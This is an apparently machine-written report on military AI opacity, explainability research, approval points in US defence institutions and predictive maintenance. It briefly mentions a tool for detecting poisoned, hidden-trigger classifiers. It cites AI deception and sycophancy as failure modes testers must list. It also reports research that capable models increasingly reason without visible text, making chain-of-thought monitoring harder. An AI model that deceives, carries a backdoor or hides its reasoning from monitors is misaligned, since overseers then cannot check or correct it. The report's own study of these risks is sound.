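# Institutional constraints on military AI and the role of explainability in defence

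## Opaque models and the military institutions that decide on their use

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use to turn data into predictions, recommendations or actions, for tasks ranging from ordering spare parts to choosing targets. Armed forces limit its use through doctrine, contracts, testing and legal review, and many of their rules call for systems whose outputs people can explain or whose development they can trace. The most capable models are a poor fit for these rules because even their developers often cannot explain why a given input led to a given output.

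How much a model's opacity matters depends on what the model is used for. Suppose one model predicts that a fuel pump on a transport aircraft will soon fail, another marks a building as a military target, and neither output comes with an explanation. A mechanic can remove the pump and test it, and if the prediction was wrong, the air force has lost some hours and perhaps a good pump. A failure the model misses is worse, since a pump that fails in flight can kill the crew. Nicholas Carroll, in a 2026 article for The Forge, an Australian defence website, describes a commander who must decide whether to strike such a building. The system's confidence is high, perhaps because it has detected a pattern of foot traffic or infrared signatures, but nobody on the spot knows that. A strike may kill civilians if the system is wrong, but delay may let the enemy escape.

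### Why large models are opaque

Models like these usually come from machine learning. To build one that recognises a failing pump, engineers give a program the records of many healthy and failed pumps. The program adjusts itself until its outputs match the records, without engineers writing out the rules. In a neural network, the design behind today's most capable models, the adjustable parts are millions or billions of numerical weights. Each output depends on a great many weights at once, so no line of code links a condition to a conclusion. Large language models, which produce text by predicting the next word, are neural networks.

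An opaque model, or black box, is a model whose route from input to output people cannot follow, even when they can inspect its parts. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, observe that an engineer can print out all the weights in a network and the signals passing through it. For all but trivial problems, no human reader can use the printout.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A model is opaque in practice when a competent person could follow it given unlimited time, but it has too many connections for anyone to do so in reality. Frequent retraining makes this worse, since a new version may arrive before anyone has finished reviewing the old one. A model is opaque in principle when nobody can understand it, including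 its developers, for instance because its inner layers don't correspond to anything a human could name. Wood and Rebera hold that virtually all models that learn from large datasets are opaque in both ways. Opacity also depends on the person, since a program that its engineer understands can be opaque to the sergeant who uses it.

Opacity and autonomy are separate problems, though debates about military AI often treat them as one. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, points out that armed forces have for decades used missiles that home in on radar signals and ship-defence guns that fire at anything approaching at a certain speed and heading. These weapons pick their own targets, but most contain no AI, and their rules are easy to understand. By contrast, a program that only recommends targets can be entirely opaque.

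### Explanation, records and predictability

Policies use the terms "explainable", "interpretable", "transparent" and "traceable" loosely, and a system can meet one of these requirements but not the others. Explainability, the broadest of them, is the degree to which people can get true and usable reasons for a system's outputs.

The surest way to get such reasons is to use an interpretable model, one simple enough to read directly. A short decision tree for the pump might check whether vibration has passed a set level, the fluid is running hot, and the pump has done more than 2,000 hours. A mechanic can follow the branches and see which condition set off the warning, though a model this small may not predict well enough.

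A post hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output, produced afterwards by a separate method. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025), a paper on transparency in military AI, describes one such method, in which analysts fit a short decision tree to the opaque model's predictions and read the tree instead. The tree is an approximation and may not match what the model did. Sheh and Monteath explain that such mismatches are hard to eliminate because any number of explanations will fit a given output, but only one matches the process that produced it, and people can generally find the mismatches only by probing the model case after case. Wood cites an image classifier for which an explanation method highlighted nearly the same parts of a dog photograph as evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute".

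Traceability means that records of a system's data, design, testing and use are enough to reconstruct how it was developed and what it did. The Pentagon's chief information officer approved an instruction in August 2026 that asks for this in AI-assisted programming. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. An investigator could learn from comparable records for a targeting model which version marked a building and that its training data contained nothing from that city, but not why the model marked that building rather than the one next door.

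A system is predictable if people know how it will behave, even if they do not know why. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, treats predictability and understandability as separate demands on military AI. Wood argues that predictability is enough for many weapons, because a soldier who knows when a weapon works and when it does not can use it responsibly without being able to explain everything it does. He grants that nobody can foresee exactly what an autonomous drone will do in an unmapped tunnel, but argues that the same is true of a soldier sent into it. Wood's test is whether people can foresee what the drone will do given a particular situation.

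William Boothby, a retired legal officer of the Royal Air Force, warns in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that a model can pass its tests by reaching right answers for wrong reasons, and that the same reasoning may later produce a disastrous answer. Test results support predictions only for conditions that resemble the test. That resemblance is a fair assumption for a pump on a familiar aircraft in peacetime, but a poor one for buildings in a new war against an enemy trying to disguise itself. *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by the campaign group Article 36, argues for a legal requirement of explicability in autonomous weapons, which would prohibit some kinds of system outright.

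### Who needs an explanation, and of what

An explanation that satisfies one person can be useless to another. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, quotes a formulation from software engineering that requires anyone who demands explainability to specify which group needs the explanation, in what context, and for which aspect of the system's behaviour. A military rule that requires only "an explainable system" specifies none of these.

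An operator may have only seconds to decide whether to accept a model's output. Wood argues that a brief explanation may leave out the factor that misled the model, while a full one would require the operator to do a computer scientist's work during combat. He has more confidence in long training with the particular system.

The commander decides where and when to use the system, and so needs to know when it fails, such as in fog or against decoys. Marijan asks whether a commander must understand how each node of a model connects to the others. A reliable list of the conditions in which the system fails would be more useful for deciding where and when to use it.

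Testers have to list what could go wrong with the system, and Boothby wants that list to be complete. His own list includes bias, misreading of the task, hacking, corrupted software, deception by the AI and sycophancy (a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear). He also wants testers to establish whether the system will reliably warn its operator when it is not working as designed.

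The legal issue is whether fighters can still be distinguished from civilians in an attack that relies on the system, and whether anyone can judge with acceptable reliability that the expected civilian harm is not excessive. Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and set different thresholds for different functions, requiring near-absolute confidence for a decision to use nuclear weapons.

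Accident investigators need fuller explanations than most users do. Sheh and Monteath give the example of a military robot that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. An explanation might show which parts of the image led to the mistake, but investigators would also want to know how training produced it, because that may suggest where else the robot will go wrong. They need the true reason, whereas Sheh and Monteath think an ordinary user, of a service robot for example, can often make do with a plausible one. It would be rash to give an operator deciding on a strike an explanation that is only plausible.

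Finally, the designer uses explanations to find and repair faults. Wood thinks designers and troubleshooters get most of the benefit from explainable AI, and that people in the field get much less.

### Where an institution can say no

Someone can refuse or restrict a system at several points before it enters use. This section names those who hold these powers in the United States; other armed forces divide them differently.

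- Doctrine sets out how forces fight. The Joint Staff, which serves the country's most senior officers, issues the doctrine that all the services share, including the publication on how to choose targets. Commanders follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances call for something else.
- The written requirement lists what a system must do, and the service that wants the system normally drafts it. If nobody asks for explanations or records at this stage, testers later have no standard to hold the system to.
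- The contract turns the requirement into a supplier's obligation. The Army, Navy and Air Force departments do most of the buying, and The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* expects this to continue under that project, a 2026 effort to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. Contracts can secure audit rights and limits on the use of government data. A supplier can also refuse the government's terms.
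- Test and evaluation means the trials by which a military establishes that a system works and is safe enough to field. Testers report, and acquisition officials decide what to do about a bad report. The leaders of Project Agincourt have written that competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems grow and which they cut, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* relates. A system could do well on all of these with nobody knowing why.
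- Legal weapons review is a state's check, before use, that it can use a new weapon lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires it of the treaty's parties. The United States is not a party and reviews weapons under its own policy. Military lawyers do the work, and they judge the weapon for its intended circumstances of use.
- Permission to connect, which the Pentagon calls an authority to operate, comes from the officials responsible for the security of a network. Their concern is hacking and data leaks more than explanation, but software that cannot join the network is of little use to anyone.
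- Command authority comes last. A commander can decline to use a system that every other office has approved.

Boothby writes for the Lieber Institute that commanders may assume the weapons their state issues are lawful, within any limits set by the legal review or the instructions for use. A reviewer who accepts an unexplained model therefore settles much of the question of its lawfulness for everyone who uses it later.

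Some of the rules that govern these decisions are binding and others are guidance, and it is not always clear from a document which it is. Treaties, statutes and the Pentagon's formal directives and instructions are binding. In 2021 the Pentagon sent out a memo with six tenets for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of the Pentagon's AI projects for the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. She told reporters that the memo was "not a department instruction", but that the Pentagon had signalled that people should implement it.

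Yet officials can also use memos to give orders. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed one to speed up the approval of weapons against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that it gave each approval step a responsible owner and a deadline, asked for legal reviews within ten days, and required a signed explanation for every rejected request. Hegseth has since issued a corrected copy (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The memo makes it more burdensome for officials to refuse a request, whereas they face few consequences for ignoring the 2021 tenets, which ask them to take care.

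### People in and on the loop

Many armed forces respond to concerns about opacity by citing human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person must start each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches these to the semi-autonomous and operator-supervised categories in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Under US policy, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on.

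The category depends on orders as well as engineering. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still made the final call on each target. A change of policy could move the same drone into another category. US doctrine already refers to a possible change of this kind. In June 2026 NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carried a Bloomberg account of the unreleased targeting publication, which Pentagon officials had revised in April. According to that account, the publication describes current practice as one in which "a human initiates actions" and envisions future systems in which AI starts them under human monitoring. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

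The consequences of a model's error depend partly on whether a human can catch it. Wood and Rebera imagine an opaque object-recognition program that flags an unarmed person as a threat. If the program only advises, someone looks at the video, sees no weapon, and the error goes no further. If the program runs inside an autonomous weapon beyond radio range, the same error can lead to an attack that nobody can stop.

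Human oversight requires the person to check the system's output. Much military AI consists of decision support systems, software that informs or recommends while a person formally decides, and that person may not understand the system or have time to check it. People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Carroll also notes the opposite problem: users reject good advice because they distrust a system whose workings they cannot see. The revised targeting publication warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight, but the warning does not give operators more time or help them understand the system.

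Another proposal, confinement, would allow opaque models only in support functions such as logistics and maintenance, where an unexplained error seems less serious. It is unclear whether errors there are in fact less serious, and whether armed forces can keep the models and their outputs within those functions.

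## What DARPA's Explainable AI programme found about users

People need something to check an opaque model's outputs against if they are to catch its errors. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon, ran its Explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021 to find out whether explanations could serve this purpose.

### Why DARPA began and how it set up the tests

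Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* describes two military problems behind the programme. An intelligence analyst receives recommendations from software that sifts large collections of images and video. Many are false alarms, and the analyst must decide which to pursue and which to report as evidence. An operator who sends autonomous vehicles on missions needs to know beforehand which missions they will handle badly. The rule-based AI of earlier decades could print out the steps of its reasoning, but users often could not understand the printout, and the systems failed on messy real-world problems. Neural networks handled those problems much better but produced no such record of their reasoning.

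Under DARPA's definition, an explainable system gives users a reason for each output and an idea of the system's strengths, weaknesses and future behaviour, which comes close to the predictability that Wood thinks soldiers need. Gunning (2016) already included the psychology of explanation in the plan, alongside new models and interfaces, when he briefed prospective bidders that August in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*.

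Eleven teams, most of them led by universities, developed the methods. Some altered neural networks so that their inner parts would correspond to things people can name. Raytheon BBN, for instance, wanted software to be able to translate its network's activity into a sentence such as "this is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". Other teams built models whose structure people could read. Others left the opaque model unchanged and fitted a simpler model to its behaviour. A twelfth team, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied what makes an explanation satisfying or useful to a person. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

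The evaluation plan had users do a task in four conditions: with the new system and a full explanation of every output, with the new system and partial explanations, with the new system and no explanations, and with a standard opaque system. Making a model more explainable can change its accuracy, so the comparison with the standard system would show any accuracy lost by changing the model. Comparing the new system with and without explanations would show how the explanations affected users.

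The evaluators planned to measure users' satisfaction, their ability to predict the system's behaviour, their success at the task and whether their trust was appropriate. Gunning and Aha call trust appropriate when a user knows when to rely on the system and when not to.

### Results from 12,700 participants

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided 1,900 of them in person or by video call, and the other 10,800 worked through the experiments alone, for example through a paid crowdsourcing website. Turek reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 set of DARPA slides, that users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave only decisions.

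Despite that preference, explanations improved users' performance only when the task was difficult enough for the help to matter. They helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. But the effort of reading an explanation could hinder users' performance. Trust rose significantly further when users could also give the system advice. In one project at the University of California, Berkeley, people wrote rules for a self-driving car about things its training had missed, which improved both the car's safety and their trust in it.

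Turek gives these findings as one-line takeaways without effect sizes, and cites an evaluation report from May 2019, halfway through the programme. Most participants worked unsupervised, so the results may not apply to analysts who use the same software every day for months.

The gains for developers are clearer. A Berkeley technique compared the parts of an image that a classifier relied on with the evidence it had used in training, and corrected some of the classifier's mistakes. Accuracy at distinguishing similar aircraft rose from 87.5% to 88.9%. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool for finding "poisoned" classifiers, in which an attacker has planted a hidden trigger that makes the model give a wrong answer. As of September 2020, a person using the tool was better at finding these classifiers than the automated detectors were.

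Rutgers University and GE Healthcare tried explanation by example. Their system showed radiologists scans that illustrated how the algorithm had decided whether a chest scan showed a collapsed lung, a common battlefield injury. The radiologists were then better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at identifying the condition. That result would be useful to someone testing the algorithm, but a medic treating the patient needs to know whether the lung has collapsed.

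### How saliency maps, counterfactuals and Shapley values work

A saliency map is a coloured overlay that marks the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. One way to make it is to hide a small square of the image, run the model again and record how far its score for "truck" falls below the score for the original image. Software repeats this across the whole image and gives the strongest colour to the squares where the score fell furthest. A faster method calculates how much the score would change if each pixel changed very slightly.

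Sheh and Monteath classify saliency maps as explanations that identify which features a model used but not how it used them. If the map highlights the truck's cab, the viewer cannot tell whether the model responded to its shape, colour or shadow. The map can still expose a crude error. If it most strongly highlights a patch that an enemy has stuck on the vehicle to confuse the classifier, the viewer has good reason to discard the output.

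A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For the fuel pump in the previous section, the explanation might be that the model would have raised no warning if the vibration reading had been 4 instead of 7. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) generate counterfactuals for software that detects cyberattacks on drones. For each alert, an algorithm searches for similar data that the model would classify differently, using only values that occur in real data and leaving fields that cannot change as they are. The operator sees the old and new values side by side, or a notice that no valid counterfactual exists.

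Several changes may reverse the same output, and which one the operator sees depends on what the designers count as a small change. A counterfactual also describes the model rather than the machine, so a mechanic who moved the vibration sensor to a quieter spot would clear the warning without fixing the pump. Nguyen and colleagues treat their counterfactuals as evidence for diagnosis rather than advice on what to do.

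Shapley values divide a prediction among the inputs that went into it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 for a problem in game theory, how to share the proceeds of joint work fairly among the members of a group. Here the inputs take the place of the members. For each input, the method works out how much the prediction changes when that input joins each possible combination of the others, and takes a weighted average. For input *i* in a set *N* of *n* inputs, the Shapley value is

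$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*S* is a combination of inputs that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the number of inputs in it, and *v*(*S*) is the model's prediction from those inputs alone. The square bracket is the difference *i* makes to the prediction when added to *S*. The fraction is the probability that exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i* when all the inputs are placed in random order.

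Suppose a model estimates the risk that a pump will fail at 0.02 with no sensor data, 0.10 with the vibration reading alone, 0.04 with the temperature reading alone and 0.20 with both. The readings can arrive in only two orders.

| Order of arrival | Added by vibration | Added by temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration, then temperature | 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Temperature, then vibration | 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16 | 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02 |
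| Average | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Vibration gets 0.12 and temperature 0.06, which together account for the whole rise of 0.18, from 0.02 to 0.20. Alone, vibration raises the risk by only 0.08 and temperature by only 0.02. The remaining 0.08 appears only when the model has both readings, and the method splits it equally between them. The averages don't show this combined effect, which a mechanic might want to know about.

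The figures do not show that vibration causes failure. A worn bearing might cause both the shaking and the breakdown, in which case damping the shaking would not make the pump less likely to fail. They also do not show that the model is right. If the true risk were 0.01, the prediction of 0.20 would be badly wrong, but the figure for vibration would still be 0.12.

The credits are also hard to calculate in practice. Most models cannot run with a reading missing, so software has to fill in plausible values, and the credits can change with the method used. The number of combinations doubles with each added input and passes a billion at thirty sensors. Programs therefore estimate the credits or use a shortcut that works for one kind of model, as Nguyen and colleagues do for models made of many decision trees.

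### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model did. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues rank the inputs to an alert by the size of their Shapley values, replace the top one with values drawn from the training data, and measure how far the model's confidence in its original answer falls. They repeat this with the top two inputs, and so on up to five, and average the drops. If the model relied on the inputs ranked highest, the drops should be large.

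A good score suggests that the explanation identified the inputs that mattered, but does not show how the model combined them. The replacement values may also produce sets of readings that never occur together on a real drone, and the model's response to those is a poor guide to its normal behaviour. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) note in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that post hoc methods often give conflicting signals about the same model output.

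Some of DARPA's teams hoped to produce better explanations by drawing them from inside the network. Sheh and Monteath argue that this grounds an explanation partly in the decision but does not guarantee that the same operation produced both the explanation and the output. They add that the person receiving an explanation may be unable to tell a faithful one from a rationalisation.

### How explanations change people's decisions

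Much of the work since the DARPA programme suggests that people don't treat unfaithful explanations sceptically, which makes those explanations more harmful. Nguyen and colleagues had 57 people, all with some experience of AI, judge 20 alerts of cyberattacks on drones. The researchers picked the alerts so that the AI was right on 14 and wrong on six. One group saw only the AI's verdicts, another could open a dashboard of explanations, and another could question a chatbot with access to the same explanations.

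| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first judgement when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Explanations made people more accurate, as DARPA had hoped. But anyone who accepted every AI verdict would have been right 70% of the time. The chatbot group did barely better than that, and its members nearly always gave up a correct judgement when the AI contradicted it. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need* (2025) found that people relied on the AI too much partly because they trusted it more and felt they understood it.

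Mishra and colleagues found something similar with 240 people who judged used-car prices. Their AI combined one assessment from photographs with another from the car's specifications. When participants could see that the two agreed, they followed the advice more, although the researchers had set the AI to be right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. Written explanations improved accuracy, but largely by making people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. An analyst could similarly trust an AI's advice too much when imagery and intercepted signals seem to point to the same building.

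Explanations may have this effect because people read them instead of checking. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that the explanation drew participants' gaze away from the shift plan they were supposed to judge. Participants liked having explanations, but their confidence and how often they accepted the AI's advice did not change significantly. The paper likens this to earlier findings that any justification, even an empty one, can raise trust.

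These results are in tension with DARPA's finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile them in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They first gave 27 people visual puzzles with one panel of a pattern missing. Participants were right 37% of the time alone and 50% of the time after seeing the AI's answer. When they were then shown an explanation, either a heatmap or a text written by a language model, their confidence rose but their accuracy was 49%. In a larger experiment with the same kind of puzzle, no form of explanation did significantly better than the AI's answer alone.

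They then tried logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI alone scored 60%. People who saw only its answer scored 48.5%, while those who also saw a language model's explanation scored 72.5%. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the explanation overruled it and found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only the answer. A reader can check a written argument against the wording of the question and find the bad step, whereas a heatmap over an abstract pattern offers much less to check. Mishra and colleagues also cite research in which people's reliance on an AI depended more on whether they could verify a claim themselves than on whether it came with an explanation.

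Even the logic students missed more than half of the AI's errors. Across the field, the average benefit of explanations is small. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it further. The effect on trust is more consistent. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI*, found a moderate positive link between explainability and trust across 90 studies. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), users who scored medical recordings gave an average trust rating of 7.3 to an opaque model, 8.4 to their own manual scoring and 8.8 to a model with explanations. At least one user trusted the model with explanations more than was warranted.

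Few experiments use military personnel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) is an exception, with 2,015 Israeli participants and a replica of a real targeting aid. Its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports that participants were averse to the AI's recommendations, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and that explanations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same experiment. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when human intelligence officers recommended it than when the AI did, but more detailed information eliminated the difference. Shereshevsky and two colleagues found no automation bias, and Shereshevsky warns against relying too much on one study.

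Closing the gap is not necessarily an improvement. If the AI is as reliable as the officers, people had been rejecting good advice, but if it is less reliable, the extra detail made them approve strikes they had been right to doubt. A military project called RELAX provides a more direct measure. Its team built scenarios in which AI agents did well in some situations and badly in others. JED's *Speed Alone Won't Bridge the AI Trust Gap* (2025) reports that users who had explanations understood more accurately how the agents worked, though this is the developers' own account of their product.

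### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that much of this effort is misdirected. In her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, she argues that a post hoc explanation that matched the opaque model in every case would be an equivalent model and could replace it. So any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. A short decision tree that agrees with an opaque model in 90% of cases misdescribes it in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

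Rudin also denies that people must usually give up accuracy to get a model they can understand, at least when the data come as a table with meaningful columns. In her best-known example, from American courts, a few rules about age and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial scoring tool whose workings are secret. She criticised DARPA's diagram of the supposed trade-off, which shows deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable method and decision trees as the reverse. The diagram was not based on data, and Gunning and Aha themselves label it "notional".

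The usual reply is that armed forces work with a great deal of imagery, video and text, which neural networks handle far better than any model a person can read. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that justify an answer by matching parts of a picture to parts of known examples. These are easier to follow than an ordinary network, but the user still has to trust that the parts the network scores as similar are ones a person would also consider similar.

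Others defend imperfect explanations for particular users, as Sheh and Monteath do for everyday users. The Carnegie Mellon tool for poisoned classifiers worked because a person could check each possible problem it flagged by running the model again. An engineer has time to do that, but an operator with only a few seconds to respond to a single alert does not.

A readable model doesn't guarantee good decisions either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see how a very simple model worked were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

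I find none of these replies, however, touches tables of sensor readings, which is the kind of data that much maintenance work depends on.

 Confinement would therefore allow opaque models in the very functions where a readable model may do the job about as well.

### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This seems at first to be what DARPA was looking for, since it is in plain words and comes from the model itself. Unlike a post hoc explanation, the written steps can also shape the answer, because a language model produces each word based on the words before it.

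The steps a network writes may not fully explain how it reached its answer. It can work out the answer internally and write steps that played no part in it. Researchers can look for this by deleting or altering some of the steps and seeing whether the answer changes. If it stays the same, the model probably did not depend on those steps.

Research from late 2026 suggests that AI models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how they solve problems. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published in November by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, links models' ability to reason without writing it down to improvements in their basic training. In December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most capable models increasingly solve hard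 problems with no visible reasoning. The institute still considers visible reasoning useful because no other method can yet fully replace it.

Whether the text counts as an explanation depends on who is reading it. The people who answered the law school questions could use a language model's argument without knowing whether it described the model's process, because they could check the argument itself. But an accident investigator who wants to know why a model marked a building would need evidence beyond the saved text, which would show what the model wrote before it answered but not whether the model had relied on it.

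## Predictive maintenance of US military aircraft and vehicles

Maintenance is a promising use for models that nobody can explain, because a mechanic can usually check a warning by looking at the part. The Pentagon spends nearly $90 billion a year on maintaining its vehicles, ships and aircraft, according to *Military Readiness* (2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

GAO uses a tyre to explain three types of maintenance. Under reactive maintenance, a unit drives on the tyre until it fails, which may wreck the suspension and injure people. Under preventive maintenance, the unit replaces the tyre every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition. Predictive maintenance combines sensor readings with the history of similar tyres to estimate when this one will wear out, so that mechanics can change it shortly before.

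### From sensor readings to a repair

Sensors record data such as vibration, temperature and pressure while the machine runs. Army units copy the readings onto portable computers, and ships send them ashore over low-capacity links. The other source of data is repair records, which show which part came off which aircraft, after how many hours, and what was wrong with it.

Software then reduces the readings to a few indicators of wear. *NSWCPD Tests AI/ML Models to Predict Submarine Compressor Failures* (Smith, 2026) describes how Navy engineers in Philadelphia are attempting this for submarine air compressors. They introduced air leaks, restricted inlets and cooling faults into a test compressor, recorded its vibrations, and trained models to distinguish faulty from normal operation. In the laboratory, the models condensed thousands of vibration readings into a small set of indicators that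 reliably identified common faults. Estimating how long a faulty compressor will keep running is harder and requires far more data.

The simplest way to estimate a part's remaining life is to extend a trend. Suppose an indicator of bearing wear has risen from 2 to 5 over the last 100 flight hours, and bearings of this type tend to fail at about 8. If wear continues at the same rate, this bearing has 100 hours left. But wear often speeds up, and some bearings fail at 6 and others at 10, so a good model estimates the chance of failure within different periods instead of giving a single number of hours. It might put the chance at 10% within 40 hours and 50% within 100. If the next routine check is 40 hours away and the unit accepts no more than a 5% risk until then, the software raises an alert.

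After an alert, the mechanic can replace the part, inspect it, order a spare and wait, or ignore the alert. Engineers use records of the mechanic's response to train the next version of the model. If the mechanic replaces a part before it fails, the records show only the minimum time it would have lasted. A successful programme therefore leaves fewer recorded failures for training later models.

Much predictive maintenance needs no AI, as GAO points out. For example, a fixed limit on one vibration sensor can trigger useful alerts. Machine learning is more useful when the warning sign is a combination of readings that no engineer has thought to specify.

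### What the services have fielded

Predictive maintenance in the US military began with helicopters. The Army started putting sensors on its Apaches in 2005 and had equipped all its Apaches and Black Hawks by 2022. The Navy and Marine Corps were using predictive maintenance on H-1 helicopters and F/A-18 fighters, and the Air Force was using it on some components of its tankers, bombers and transports. Predictive maintenance of ships and ground vehicles was mostly at the pilot stage. The Pentagon's inspector general found that no service regularly replaced parts because of a forecast, even on aircraft.

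The Air Force has since gone further, though the evidence is thin. Its PANDA software, from C3 AI, draws on sensor data and written maintenance logs. According to Primary Ignition's *The Predictive Maintenance Edge* (2026), which relies heavily on company claims, PANDA became the service's official system of record for predictive maintenance in 2023. C3 AI, which sells the software, forecasts savings of up to $5 billion a year for the Pentagon.

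The services' most persuasive results concern safety. Sensors on an Apache detected a fault in a nose gearbox that might have failed within a few hours, and an Army commander told GAO that finding it may have saved two lives. On H-1 helicopters, mechanics replaced contaminated or cracked bearings in time to avoid an estimated 29 emergency landings. Finding a cracked bearing is good evidence that the alert was right, although nobody can know how many of those flights would have ended in an emergency landing.

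The Navy also credits predictive maintenance with reducing "physiological episodes", in which pilots suffer from lack of oxygen or loss of cabin pressure, by about 80% on its F/A-18s and related jets. These episodes had risen from 13 in fiscal 2010 to 165 in fiscal 2017, and the Navy introduced its tool in 2019. The timing is consistent with the Navy's claim but does not rule out other causes.

The Army reported that predictive maintenance avoided $24 million in costs and freed 6,237 working hours on Chinook helicopters, and avoided $215 million and freed 5,324 hours on Black Hawks. These savings equal about $3,800 per hour freed on Chinooks and $40,000 on Black Hawks, so most of the money must come from something other than labour. Army officials told GAO that they lacked the measures and historical data to show that predictive maintenance had improved readiness.

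GAO made 16 recommendations and had closed nine of them as implemented by January 2026. Each service now has an office or body in charge of the work. Six of the seven open recommendations are for the Army, Marine Corps and Air Force to set measurable goals for predictive maintenance or to monitor its results. Only the Navy had done both. The missing goals and monitoring matter more when a model is opaque, because a service that can't explain its alerts needs a good count of how often they are right.

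Most of the obstacles GAO found had little to do with algorithms. Air Force officials had no extra spare parts to support predictive maintenance on the KC-135 tanker, and the office leading the effort had no authority to stock more. The four services lost about 29,000 uniformed maintainers between 2007 and 2021, and those who remained were reluctant to spend time on machines that had not yet broken.

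They also doubted the predictions, sometimes with good reason. In the Navy's first shipboard trial, the crew did not act on the alerts, partly because some algorithms were wrong. For a second trial on the same ship, the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who then acted on more of the alerts. Because the Navy made both changes at once, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better predictions and how much from explaining them to the crew.

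### Why a mechanic wants a reason for each alert

A model can detect most failing parts and still be wrong in most of its alerts. Suppose software monitors 1,000 parts, of which 20 will fail soon. It correctly flags 16 of those (80%) but also wrongly flags 49 of the 980 healthy parts (5%). Mechanics then get 65 alerts, of which only about one in four points to a failing part. Healthy parts outnumber failing ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more alerts than the real failures do.

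Overall accuracy hides this. The model is right about 947 of the 1,000 parts, or 94.7%, but software that never raised an alert would be right about 98%. Gazzetta's *Οι Αμερικανοί πεζοναύτες επιστρατεύουν την AI*, a Greek article on a Marine Corps project, reports that in April 2026 Lieutenant General William Swan gave almost 90% accuracy as a benchmark for useful maintenance tools. If that means being right about 90% of all parts, software that never raised an alert would pass. If it means that nine alerts in ten should be right, a model that catches 16 failures could wrongly flag only about two of the 980 healthy parts.

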